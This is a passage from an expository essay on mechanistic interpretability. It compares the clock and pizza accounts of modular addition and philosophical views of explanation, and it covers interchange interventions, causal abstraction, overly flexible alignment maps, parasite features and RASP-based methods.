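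Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to a tiny change in the first number's vector with how it responds to the same change in the second's. The responses match in the pizza because it uses only the sum of the two vectors, but in the clock the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means the score depends heavily on the difference, as the extra factor in the pizza formula implies. When the researchers cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

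Both measures depend only on how the network's scores respond to its input vectors, so neither requires reading the hidden layers. The two networks agree on every answer but give different scores, so they count as weakly equivalent only if the output is the answer the network picks. If the output is the whole list of scores, they compute different functions. A replica's perfect output match can mean that it matches the answers or that it matches the scores, and matching the scores reveals much more about the procedure.

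Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention they kept and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza to the clock, with possible hybrids in between. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy placed the numbers on circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the procedures of those networks for later work.

### One algorithm or two?

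Several later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seem. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. They propose that networks follow an approximate version of the theorem. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers close together on that circle, and the network picks the number that best fits all the circles.

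To support this, they trained transformers and plain feedforward networks with one to four layers on many values of $p$. When they replaced the inputs of the neurons with fitted sine waves, the networks lost little accuracy across many training settings. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$, as their theory predicts.

This is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which a programmer can write using different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute the same features in very different ways, and they place the agreement between the circuits at Marr's computational level. Their template specifies more than the function the network computes, because a lookup table would return the same sums without following the template. But it does not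 specify the steps on which the clock and pizza circuits differ.

A second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further, concluding that networks classed as clocks and as pizzas use the same algorithm and that the clock doesn't arise in practice. The researchers studied the values that enter the first layer of neurons after attention, grouping the neurons by the circle they use. These values should form a circle on the clock account, with one point for each sum, but fill a disc on the pizza account, as midpoints do. The researchers found discs in both types of network, including a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock.

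The evidence for the shared disc is strong, but the conclusion seems too broad. The theorem behind it assumes that each first-layer neuron receives one wave that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$. This already excludes the clock, which needs a product. The assumption fits most neurons well, but the paper's appendix reports that in networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also respond to the sum $a+b$. The older measures still show a difference between networks with fixed and ordinary attention. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two groups were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetry, which the researchers label a very strong difference, but only 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance. Neither measure classifies every network correctly.

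*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the distinction, comparing networks trained by different learning rules on sums with $p = 31$. The paper warns that a good fit to one formula proves little. The waves used in the clock formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated from the pizza formula, and the reverse was also true. The paper therefore measures how much the pizza formula adds once the other waves are in the model. It added 19 percentage points for artificial pizza scores, but at most about 0.1 for the trained networks. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 for every trained network, higher than in the clock network of Zhong and colleagues.

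These networks' scores are clearly not pizza-like, but that doesn't prove the networks follow the clock's steps. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained feedforward networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side. Those networks score like the clock on both measures, but their first layer keeps the two angles separate instead of adding them. So even a match on every score can leave more than one procedure possible.

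Part of the dispute is about how finely to divide a procedure into steps. In the pizza account, the feedforward block doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked this by running the block on all possible inputs and comparing the results. The doubling description was therefore itself a replica of the block, supported by matching outputs. The 2024 paper describes the doubling step as a form of numerical integration, in which the neurons' contributions add up to an approximate integral. An explanation can be faithful at one level of detail and still contain a black box at a finer level. If two networks double the angle by different means, whether they follow the same procedure depends on whether doubling counts as one step.

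### Which accounts of explanation accept a replica?

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to provide, and a replica that matches every output is a good explanation on some accounts and a poor one on others.

On pragmatic accounts, an explanation only has to allow prediction and control, so a replica that matches a component and can take its place easily qualifies. Requiring the replica to follow the component's actual steps would only add work for someone who needs nothing more. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who require much more than prediction, agree that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for.

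The pragmatist view runs into difficulty when people's needs change. The formula `(a+b)%59` correctly predicts every answer from both of Zhong and colleagues' networks. But when the researchers reduced each network to a single circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. No one could have predicted this from the formula. A pragmatist can consistently say that the formula explained the networks for one purpose and not for another. But then the formula stops being an explanation as soon as someone decides to modify the network, even though nothing about the network has changed.

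Other philosophers connect understanding with compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi present Daniel Wilkenfeld's view, people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. This view has the advantage of distinguishing the lookup table from the remainder formula without anyone having to examine the network's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone can't be enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

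A more serious problem for replicas is that the clock and pizza networks have the same best explanation if we judge only by answers. That explanation is more about addition than about either network.

A defender of compression could respond by compressing more data. Zhong and colleagues recorded $59^3$, or 205,379, scores from the fixed-attention network after isolating one circle. The clock formula left about 24.6% of the variation unexplained, and the pizza formula 0.8%. If one encodes the remaining errors as normally distributed noise, the pizza formula saves

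$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{24.6}{0.8} \approx 2.5$$

bits per score, or around 500,000 bits altogether. The extra factor in the formula takes only about 20 characters, or 160 bits. On this richer data, compression favours the right formula by an enormous margin. Adding the network's internal activations to the data would narrow the choice further. So a compression account accepts a replica as an explanation of whatever data the replica compresses, and it is up to the researcher to include enough of the network in that data.

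Philip Kitcher's closely related account holds that science explains by unification, deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. The work of McCracken and colleagues is attractive on this account because one template covers networks of different depths and designs that had seemed to need separate explanations. A small set of programs that covered most of GPT-2's attention heads would be attractive for the same reason. But the formula `(a+b)%59` unifies even more, because it covers every network, calculator or person that does this addition correctly. Kitcher guards against empty patterns by requiring them to be stringent, meaning that they must restrict which arguments count as instances. However, the formula tightly restricts the answers but doesn't restrict the steps used to reach them. As with compression, the remedy is to require the explanation to cover facts about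 the inside of the network.

Carl Craver and other philosophers of neuroscience defend a mechanistic account, on which explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised. Kaplan and Craver apply this to models through a condition they call model-to-mechanism mapping. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. On this view, a program that reproduces the component's outputs without such a mapping describes or predicts the component but doesn't explain it. The rotation program could explain the component, but only if someone shows which activations stand for its variables `x` and `y`, and that changing those activations affects the answer as the program implies.

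The argument for this condition is that explanations meeting it correctly predict how altered networks behave. The pizza account includes the midpoint between the two numbers, which is near the centre of the circle when the numbers are nearly opposite. This is why the fixed-attention network fails at particular differences between the numbers when it has only one circle left. A model without a counterpart to the midpoint can't explain these failures.

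One objection is that the condition doesn't specify how detailed the mapping has to be. A complete mapping would reproduce every weight, which would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader. Any shorter mapping leaves some step unexplained, like the angle-doubling in the pizza account. How much detail to include again depends on what people want to know, so mechanists can't avoid the pragmatist's point entirely. They can still insist that once someone has chosen a level of detail, the network determines whether the mapping holds. Even that assumes researchers can tell a real correspondence from one they have read into the activations, which takes causal experiments.

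### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with the mechanists. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions. It must be about the network itself, not a larger system that samples text from it or gives it tools. It must also refer to real entities in the network, trace a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps, and be falsifiable.

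The attention programs that Claude wrote for Hayes and colleagues would probably not qualify under this definition. They are about individual heads and are easy to falsify, but many could rely on a grammar parser that has no known counterpart in the model, and they leave out the heads' queries and keys. The programs could still be useful as descriptions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that other kinds of interpretability are worthless.

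Their conditions assume that there is something definite for an explanation to match. They call this the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of its own learned structures, and argue that it is unique. The dispute over modular addition casts some doubt on this, since two groups studied the same trained network and described its algorithm differently. One group may be wrong, or each may be right at its own level of detail. If each is right, the ur-explanation might be unique only after someone has chosen a level.

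A companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, asks how to choose between explanations that meet the conditions. It was partly a response to another case of this kind, in which two teams had published apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from several schools in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them. Applying some of these formulas to the digit component's 100 answers gives the following results:

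| Virtue | What it measures | Lookup table | Remainder formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Probability that the explanation gives to the recorded data | 1 | 1 |
| Co-explanation | Log of how much likelier it makes the data together than taken one by one | 0 | 0 |
| Fruitfulness | Probability that it gives to data collected later | 1 | 1 |
| Conciseness | Length of the explanation | 332 bits | 64 bits |
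| Hard-to-varyness | Whether every small edit fails to improve it | yes | yes |

Co-explanation is zero for both programs because each gives every individual answer a probability of 1, so taking the answers together can't make them more likely. This is a little surprising for a measure meant to reward explanations that connect separate facts.

The last row is stranger. The physicist David Deutsch argued that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever happens. A lookup table seems like the opposite of that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

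$$\log(\text{accuracy of } E) - \text{complexity of } E.$$

Changing any digit in a perfect table makes one recorded answer wrong. The accuracy falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the table passes. But if the researcher hasn't recorded the answer for 9 and 9, that entry can be any digit without reducing the accuracy, which is the kind of freedom Deutsch objects to. The formula captures his idea when the data are incomplete, but not when they are a complete record of a small component.

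Only conciseness is left to separate the two programs, and by that standard the remainder formula would still be better even if the component really worked by rotation. It would be unfair to hold this against the whole framework, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability and a causal chain as essential and use the other virtues to choose among the explanations that remain. But the virtues can't replace a test of the steps. A researcher who applied them to replicas, with only outputs as data, would be judging how neatly each program describes the outputs.

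All of this would be of little use if humans couldn't understand the true steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the network relies on it but nobody can translate it into terms people understand. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that such concepts don't matter much. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity, and the weak version is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either version and haven't yet defined the class. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the weak version is true.

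The pizza algorithm is a small piece of evidence in favour. No one taught it to the networks, and no one would think of adding on a clock that way, but people can follow it once they have seen the picture. One can also argue that a network that generalises must rely on regularities, which allow a shorter description. But a short description can still be unreadable, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own remark about zip files illustrates. The evidence from modular addition is also mixed. Roughly two-thirds of the accurate one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had no circles and remained unexplained in that paper, although a child can learn the task. Later work may well explain them. If some components do rely on alien concepts, a replica might be the only description of them that people can read, and it would describe what they do without giving their steps.

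## How can one test that a program follows the component's own steps?

In a causal test, a researcher overwrites a value inside the running network, makes the corresponding change in the program, and checks whether their outputs still match. This can distinguish between programs that give the same outputs on every ordinary input, because their outputs may differ once a value is changed partway through the calculation.

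### Swapping one value between two runs

The smallest useful example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two programs for it:

- First program: `(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)`
- Second program: `(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)`

Suppose two programs each take two bits as input and compute two intermediate values before their output, and they agree on all four inputs. We run both programs on (0,0), but in each we replace one intermediate value with the value it has when the input is (1,1).

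| Program | Value inserted from (1,1) | Output on (0,0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | `a OR b` = 1 | 1 |
| First | `a AND b` = 1 | 0 |
| Second | `a AND NOT b` = 0 | 0 |
| Second | `NOT a AND b` = 0 | 0 |

Setting `a OR b` to 1 while `a AND b` stays at 0 makes the first program output 1. No single insertion changes the second program's output, because its two intermediate values are 0 for both (1,1) and (0,0).

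This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The input being run is the base, and the input that supplies the inserted value is the source. To do the same in a network, a researcher records the activations on the source, runs the network on the base, and overwrites the activations that stand for the swapped variable with the recorded ones. The alignment map specifies which activations stand for which variable.

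Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses such interventions to define what it means for a network or a brain to carry out an algorithm. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network and then translating the result into the program's variables gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching change in the program.

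In practice researchers report how often the outputs agree. Write $P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the program's output on base $b$ when variable $V$ has its value from source $s$, and $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output after the matching swap. In the definition that Méloux and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) for $V$ is

$$\operatorname{IIA}(V) = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[P_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

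where $X$ is the set of inputs and the bracket counts 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't. With many inputs, researchers use a random sample of pairs.

One network small enough to check by hand has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$, and it outputs 1 if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above one half.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
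| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $h_1$ stand for `a OR b` and $h_2$ for `a AND b`. Copying $h_1$ from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0) gives $2 - 0 = 2$, so the network outputs 1, as the first program predicts. The network's outputs also match this program's predictions for the other swaps, so the program scores 100% on both variables.

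The second program fails on this network under every possible map. The hidden neurons have the same values for (0,1) and (1,0), so copying any of their values between those two runs leaves the output at 1. But if we copy the value of `a AND NOT b` from the second program's run on (0,1) into its run on (1,0), its output drops to 0.

A wrong program can still get a fairly good score. If a researcher lets $h_1$ stand for `a AND NOT b`, the second program correctly predicts 10 of the 16 swaps (62.5%). In four of those ten, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

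### Choosing a swap that can fail

The digit component shows why some swaps are uninformative. The remainder program has one intermediate value, the sum. If we copy the sum from a run on 2 and 3 into a run on 0 and 1, the program outputs 5, the same as in the first run. But if a layer's activations fully determine the component's output, copying the whole layer between runs also carries over the first run's answer, whatever method the component uses. If the map assigned the whole layer to the sum, a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that the component computes the sum.

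The rotation program yields a riskier prediction. It represents the answer as a point with two coordinates, `x` and `y`, which a researcher can swap separately. The point is at $(0.81, 0.59)$ for 0 and 1, and at $(-1, 0)$ for 2 and 3. Copying only `x` from the run on 2 and 3 into the run on 0 and 1 gives $(-1, 0.59)$, which lies at about 150 degrees. The nearest mark is at 144 degrees, so the program outputs 4, which is not the answer to either problem. No swap of a value in the remainder or subtraction program would give 4 here. If the component also output 4 after the matching swap, this would be strong evidence that it uses a circle.

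Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, relies on swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs on which, according to the hypothesis, the variable has the same value. The researcher also replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with ones from random inputs. If the network's performance drops, the hypothesis has left out something that matters. In the XOR network, `a OR b` is 1 for both (0,1) and (1,1), so copying $h_1$ from the second run into the first should leave the output at 1, and it does, even though $h_1$ changes from 1 to 2.

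Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the program's variables, but the program fit after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that a variable could be a direction across many neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation to make the network's outputs under swaps match the program's. The training therefore picks the map between variables and neurons that does best on the same test the program has to pass, so it is important to know how much freedom the map has.

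### What replacing an attention pattern tests

Hayes and colleagues call their replacement of attention patterns interchange interventions, but they inserted only each program's finished pattern and never set the program's intermediate values. As with the four correct digit programs, this test can't distinguish between programs that produce the same pattern by different steps.

Testing the steps would be hard because the programs take the raw sentence as input, while the heads take the residual stream. Suppose a head in the tenth layer attends from each verb to its subject, and a program reproduces this by calling a grammar parser. The nine layers below may already have marked the subject, so that the head only has to match a query with that mark. The parser then corresponds to work done mostly in those layers. The program may be a good summary of the network up to and including the head,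 but it doesn't describe the head's own calculation.

The mismatch is smallest in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little besides the tokens and their positions. In later layers, a researcher can change a head's input without changing the text, for instance by copying in the residual stream from another sentence. The head's pattern would change, but the program would return the same pattern as before, so it can't be used to predict the results of this kind of experiment, which could reveal the head's steps.

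This also affects replacement tests that involve many heads. Replacing heads in the early layers changes the input to later heads, so the patterns of any remaining real heads may shift. Programs that replace later heads read the original text, so they don't respond to this change. That could help or harm the model's predictions, but either way the programs behave differently from the heads they replace.

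A fairer program for a single head would take the head's actual input, or at least variables that somebody has shown how to read from it, such as "this token is a subject". It would probably be shorter, because it wouldn't need the parser. But each variable would need its own alignment map and its own test.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations pass such tests in a network small enough that they could list the candidates. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, as a network on its own. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total.

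They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate programs and searching for neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each program. So even a perfect score on interchange interventions did not show which program the network follows or where it does so.

The 45,500 readings come from a weaker test than the 159 mappings. A reading only had to be consistent with the activations that occur when the network runs normally on XOR data, so the same neuron can pass with different readings. In one circuit of a second XOR network, a neuron can be read as "not both inputs are 1" or as "neither input is 1", depending on where one draws the line between its high and low activations. The neuron evidently has three levels, one for each possible number of ones, and either line separates them consistently. Similarly, the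 neuron $h_1$ in the hand-checked network is `a OR b` with a line at 0.5 and `a AND b` with a line at 1.5.

An interchange intervention can rule out the hypothesis that $h_1$ stands for `a AND b`. If it did, its value would be 0 on both (0,1) and (0,0), so copying $h_1$ from the first run into the second should have no effect. In fact, the copy changes the output from 0 to 1.

The first two readings that Méloux and colleagues list for that circuit differ even less. They assign the same gates to every neuron except the last, and their gates for the last neuron differ only when both of its inputs are 0. No ordinary input produces that combination, but a swap would. In this second network, 114,230 readings passed the weaker test. The researchers tried 56 XOR formulas as programs, and only four had a mapping that passed the interchange test. One of the four, `NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b))`,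 is the first program above with its negations rearranged. Interventions therefore rule out far more candidates than recorded activations do, but they still leave more than one.

Larger networks have many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

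Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the tasks increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving less room for alternative explanations. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. In a network somewhat larger than the logic-gate ones, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

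The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, and ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more node. In their experiments, preferring the simplest or smallest candidate didn't single one out. The bit counts for the digit programs give a similar reason for caution, since a small lead may only reflect the choice of language. Méloux and colleagues place more hope in a stricter causal requirement, under which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any component out. (Someone who only wants prediction or control can live with several explanations.)

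### A flexible enough map fits anything

Each mapping in the XOR experiments assigned a variable to particular neurons. A more flexible map can make the test pass almost regardless of what the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

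- There are at most countably many inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The hand-checked XOR network breaks the second assumption because (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden activations, which is why no map could fit the second program to it. A tiny change satisfies the assumption. If $h_1$ is $a + 1.01b$ instead of $a+b$, the network still computes XOR in essentially the same way, but all four inputs have different hidden activations.

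A perfect map for the second program then exists. To build one, we give each of the four inputs its own code number for the variable `a AND NOT b` and another for `NOT a AND b`. A swap can combine the first code from any input with the second code from any input, so there are 16 combinations. Four of them use both codes from the same input, and the map must send these to the network's activations on that input. For each of the other 12, we look up what the second program would output and pick any unused setting of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that makes the network output the same. There are infinitely many such settings, and a complicated enough reversible function can connect each combination with its chosen setting.

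The score is now 100%, although the network is still adding its inputs and hasn't begun to compute `a AND NOT b`. The map's 12 choices amount to a lookup table of the program's answers.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one, using a task in which a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The program they tested has a single yes-or-no variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the answer.

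They tried to align this program with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% at every size even for untrained models, which have random weights and cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of its training. A linear map's scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and were nearly perfect only once training was complete.

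The researchers measured these scores on examples they had not used to train the maps, so the maps had done more than memorise particular pairs. There is no reason to expect a random network to have computed the order of the names, but its activations still carry a scrambled record of the text. A powerful map can learn to recover the order from that record and to find changes in the activations that make the network output the right name, so the map performs steps that the explanation attributes to the network.

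The map had a low IIA when the test texts used names absent from the training texts. Training also doesn't always find the map that exists according to the theorem. In the comparison task with two pairs of objects, one program scored about 50% even with a non-linear map, apparently because that map was not powerful enough.

### Charging for the map

A description length that counts only the program is therefore incomplete, and the bits of the map have to be added to it.

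Naming 10 neurons out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. A direction in a layer with 1,024 activations takes 1,024 numbers, or about 16,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is far more than a short program takes. Each swap with a yes-or-no outcome gives at most one bit of evidence, so a thousand successful swaps can't justify a direction that was fitted to them. The researcher can avoid this problem by testing the direction on new swaps, but as the experiment with random networks shows, new swaps of the same kind don't reveal whether the map is doing the calculation.

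A similar problem arose earlier with probes, since a powerful probe may compute the quantity it is meant to read from the activations. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate. Researchers can check how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels, report its accuracy together with its complexity, or use a minimum description length probe, which measures the effort of extracting the information as well as the mistakes. Any of these could be adapted to alignment maps, and researchers have already applied the first to causal abstraction. But Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled, and they recommend deciding case by case how complex a map to allow.

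Another option is to use a map from activations to variables that doesn't have to be learned. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes a pruning method that keeps some of a network's activations, replaces the mechanisms behind the others, and uses the kept activations directly as the variables of the reduced model. This map takes very few bits to specify, so little of the calculation can be hidden in it. However, the method will miss a variable that is spread over many neurons, as variables in trained networks often are.

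Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that fits it under some map, since the map lets someone control the network's outputs. But they deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do on untried inputs, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task, as evidence that better maps can support such predictions.

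This fits the failure on unfamiliar names and gives researchers something to measure. They still need to count the map's bits, because a powerful map trained on enough different names might well succeed with new ones too. A network with random weights is a useful control. If the same kind of map does equally well on it, the map's success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced.

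### Simple maps can mislead too

Restricting researchers to linear maps would block the most contorted constructions, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can pass the test with a variable that the network doesn't use. In one example, a language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The model's activations also record whether the subject is a man or a woman, which doesn't affect that choice. A researcher proposes the absurd program "use a plural verb if the subject is female".

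Suppose that one activation, $x$, is $-1$ for a man and $+1$ for a woman, and that another, $y$, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Every test sentence has a singular subject, with $y = -1$. A linear map can describe the same state by the two numbers

$$z_1 = x, \qquad z_2 = y - 1.5x.$$

The inverse map is $x = z_1$ and $y = z_2 + 1.5z_1$. For a sentence about a man, $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 0.5$. Copying $z_1 = 1$ from a sentence about a woman, while leaving $z_2$ unchanged, gives $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, and the verb becomes plural. Only the map connects gender to the verb, so this result wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb.

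A pure rotation is more limited. In the same example, it can shift $y$ by at most half the change in $x$, so it can raise $y$ from $-1$ only to 0. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce such parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a less absurd case in Llama-3.1-8B. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, the units sum to 11, so they carry a one into the tens column. A published benchmark included the hypothesis that the model also computes a carry variable, but researchers couldn't locate it with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two dimensions. They could then copy "no carry" from the run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 and change the answer from 91 to 81, which is the answer the program gives without the carry. Such swaps worked far more reliably than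 with a rotation alone.

The researchers then removed the two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing two random dimensions gave about the same accuracy. So the supposed carry variable can control the answer, but the model can add almost as well without it. They also found that they could link the same carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the model uses it as a carry.

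Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the removal test, which is that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, setting to zero the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model impaired its addition far more. A program's variable ought to pass both tests, because inserting a value shows that it can affect the output, and removing it helps to show whether the network relies on it.

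An earlier exchange suggests some caution about calling features spurious. Other researchers had described similar illusions, in which the inserted change partly uses directions that have no effect on the output. Their critics replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly along such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore base their argument on the two directions being causally unrelated in the model, though they admit that this is hard to define precisely in a deep network. Knowledge of English settles the question in the gender example, but there may be no such knowledge for an unfamiliar component.

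### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks follow the same algorithm. They do this without proposing a program. They start from the idea that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other.

One can test whether two networks follow the same algorithm by making variants of each, altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. One then checks whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar to the extent that a linear function can convert one into the other. If both networks follow the same algorithm, the network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score, called congruity,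 is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and check the result and two that count to detect duplicates. They translated each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and lower between networks with different ones. It also reflected how different the algorithms were, averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

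This result is encouraging because the networks nearly always give the right answer, so their outputs alone could hardly have told them apart. But the variants all came from six hand-built transformers, through a procedure designed to preserve the algorithm. Networks that learn the same algorithm independently might encode it in less similar ways.

The test also gave sensible results on trained language models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for choosing the right name and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

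Their theory also accounts for how flexible the maps are, though it doesn't measure this in bits. For a given algorithm and set of allowed maps, they measure how far apart the networks that count as carrying out the algorithm can be, and call this spread interpretive compression. Allowing more maps means more networks count, and the spread is largest when the maps are unrestricted. Their upper limit on how different two algorithms can be, given how similar the networks' activations are, depends on this spread. Similar activations therefore guarantee less about how similar the algorithms are when researchers allow more flexible maps.

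The method suggests a way to test replicas without fitting a map for each variable. A researcher could translate a candidate program into a small transformer, as Sun and Toneva did with their six algorithms, make variants of it, and compare them with the component. High congruity would be good evidence that the program and the component share an algorithm. Low congruity would be harder to interpret, because a hand-built transformer may store the same intermediate values in a form that no linear function can convert into the component's.

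## Can a program be read off the weights, and what if no short one exists?

Turning a program into a small transformer is much easier than turning a trained transformer into a program. Sun and Toneva could build networks from their six algorithms because they had written them in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. RASP also helps in the opposite direction, where researchers can try to rewrite the weights as code instead of guessing a program from a component's outputs.

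### A language that mirrors a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and computes everything else from them. The `select` operation compares a query at each position with a key at every position and returns a grid of matches, much like an attention pattern. The `aggregate` operation averages a value over the matching positions, as an attention head does. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as a feedforward block does. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

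Suppose a program must find the most frequent letter in `abbcb`. It can represent each letter as a list with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the lists over all positions gives 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, and the program returns the letter with the largest share.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can make networks whose algorithm they know. But the program a person would write for a task may not be the one a trained network uses. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their RASP programs with those in transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and for reversing a string the patterns matched only partially.

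### Earlier routes from weights to code

One early idea was to train a model to turn compiled weights back into code. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generated random RASP programs, compiled them, and used the pairs of code and weights as training data. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so success on them doesn't carry over directly to trained networks.

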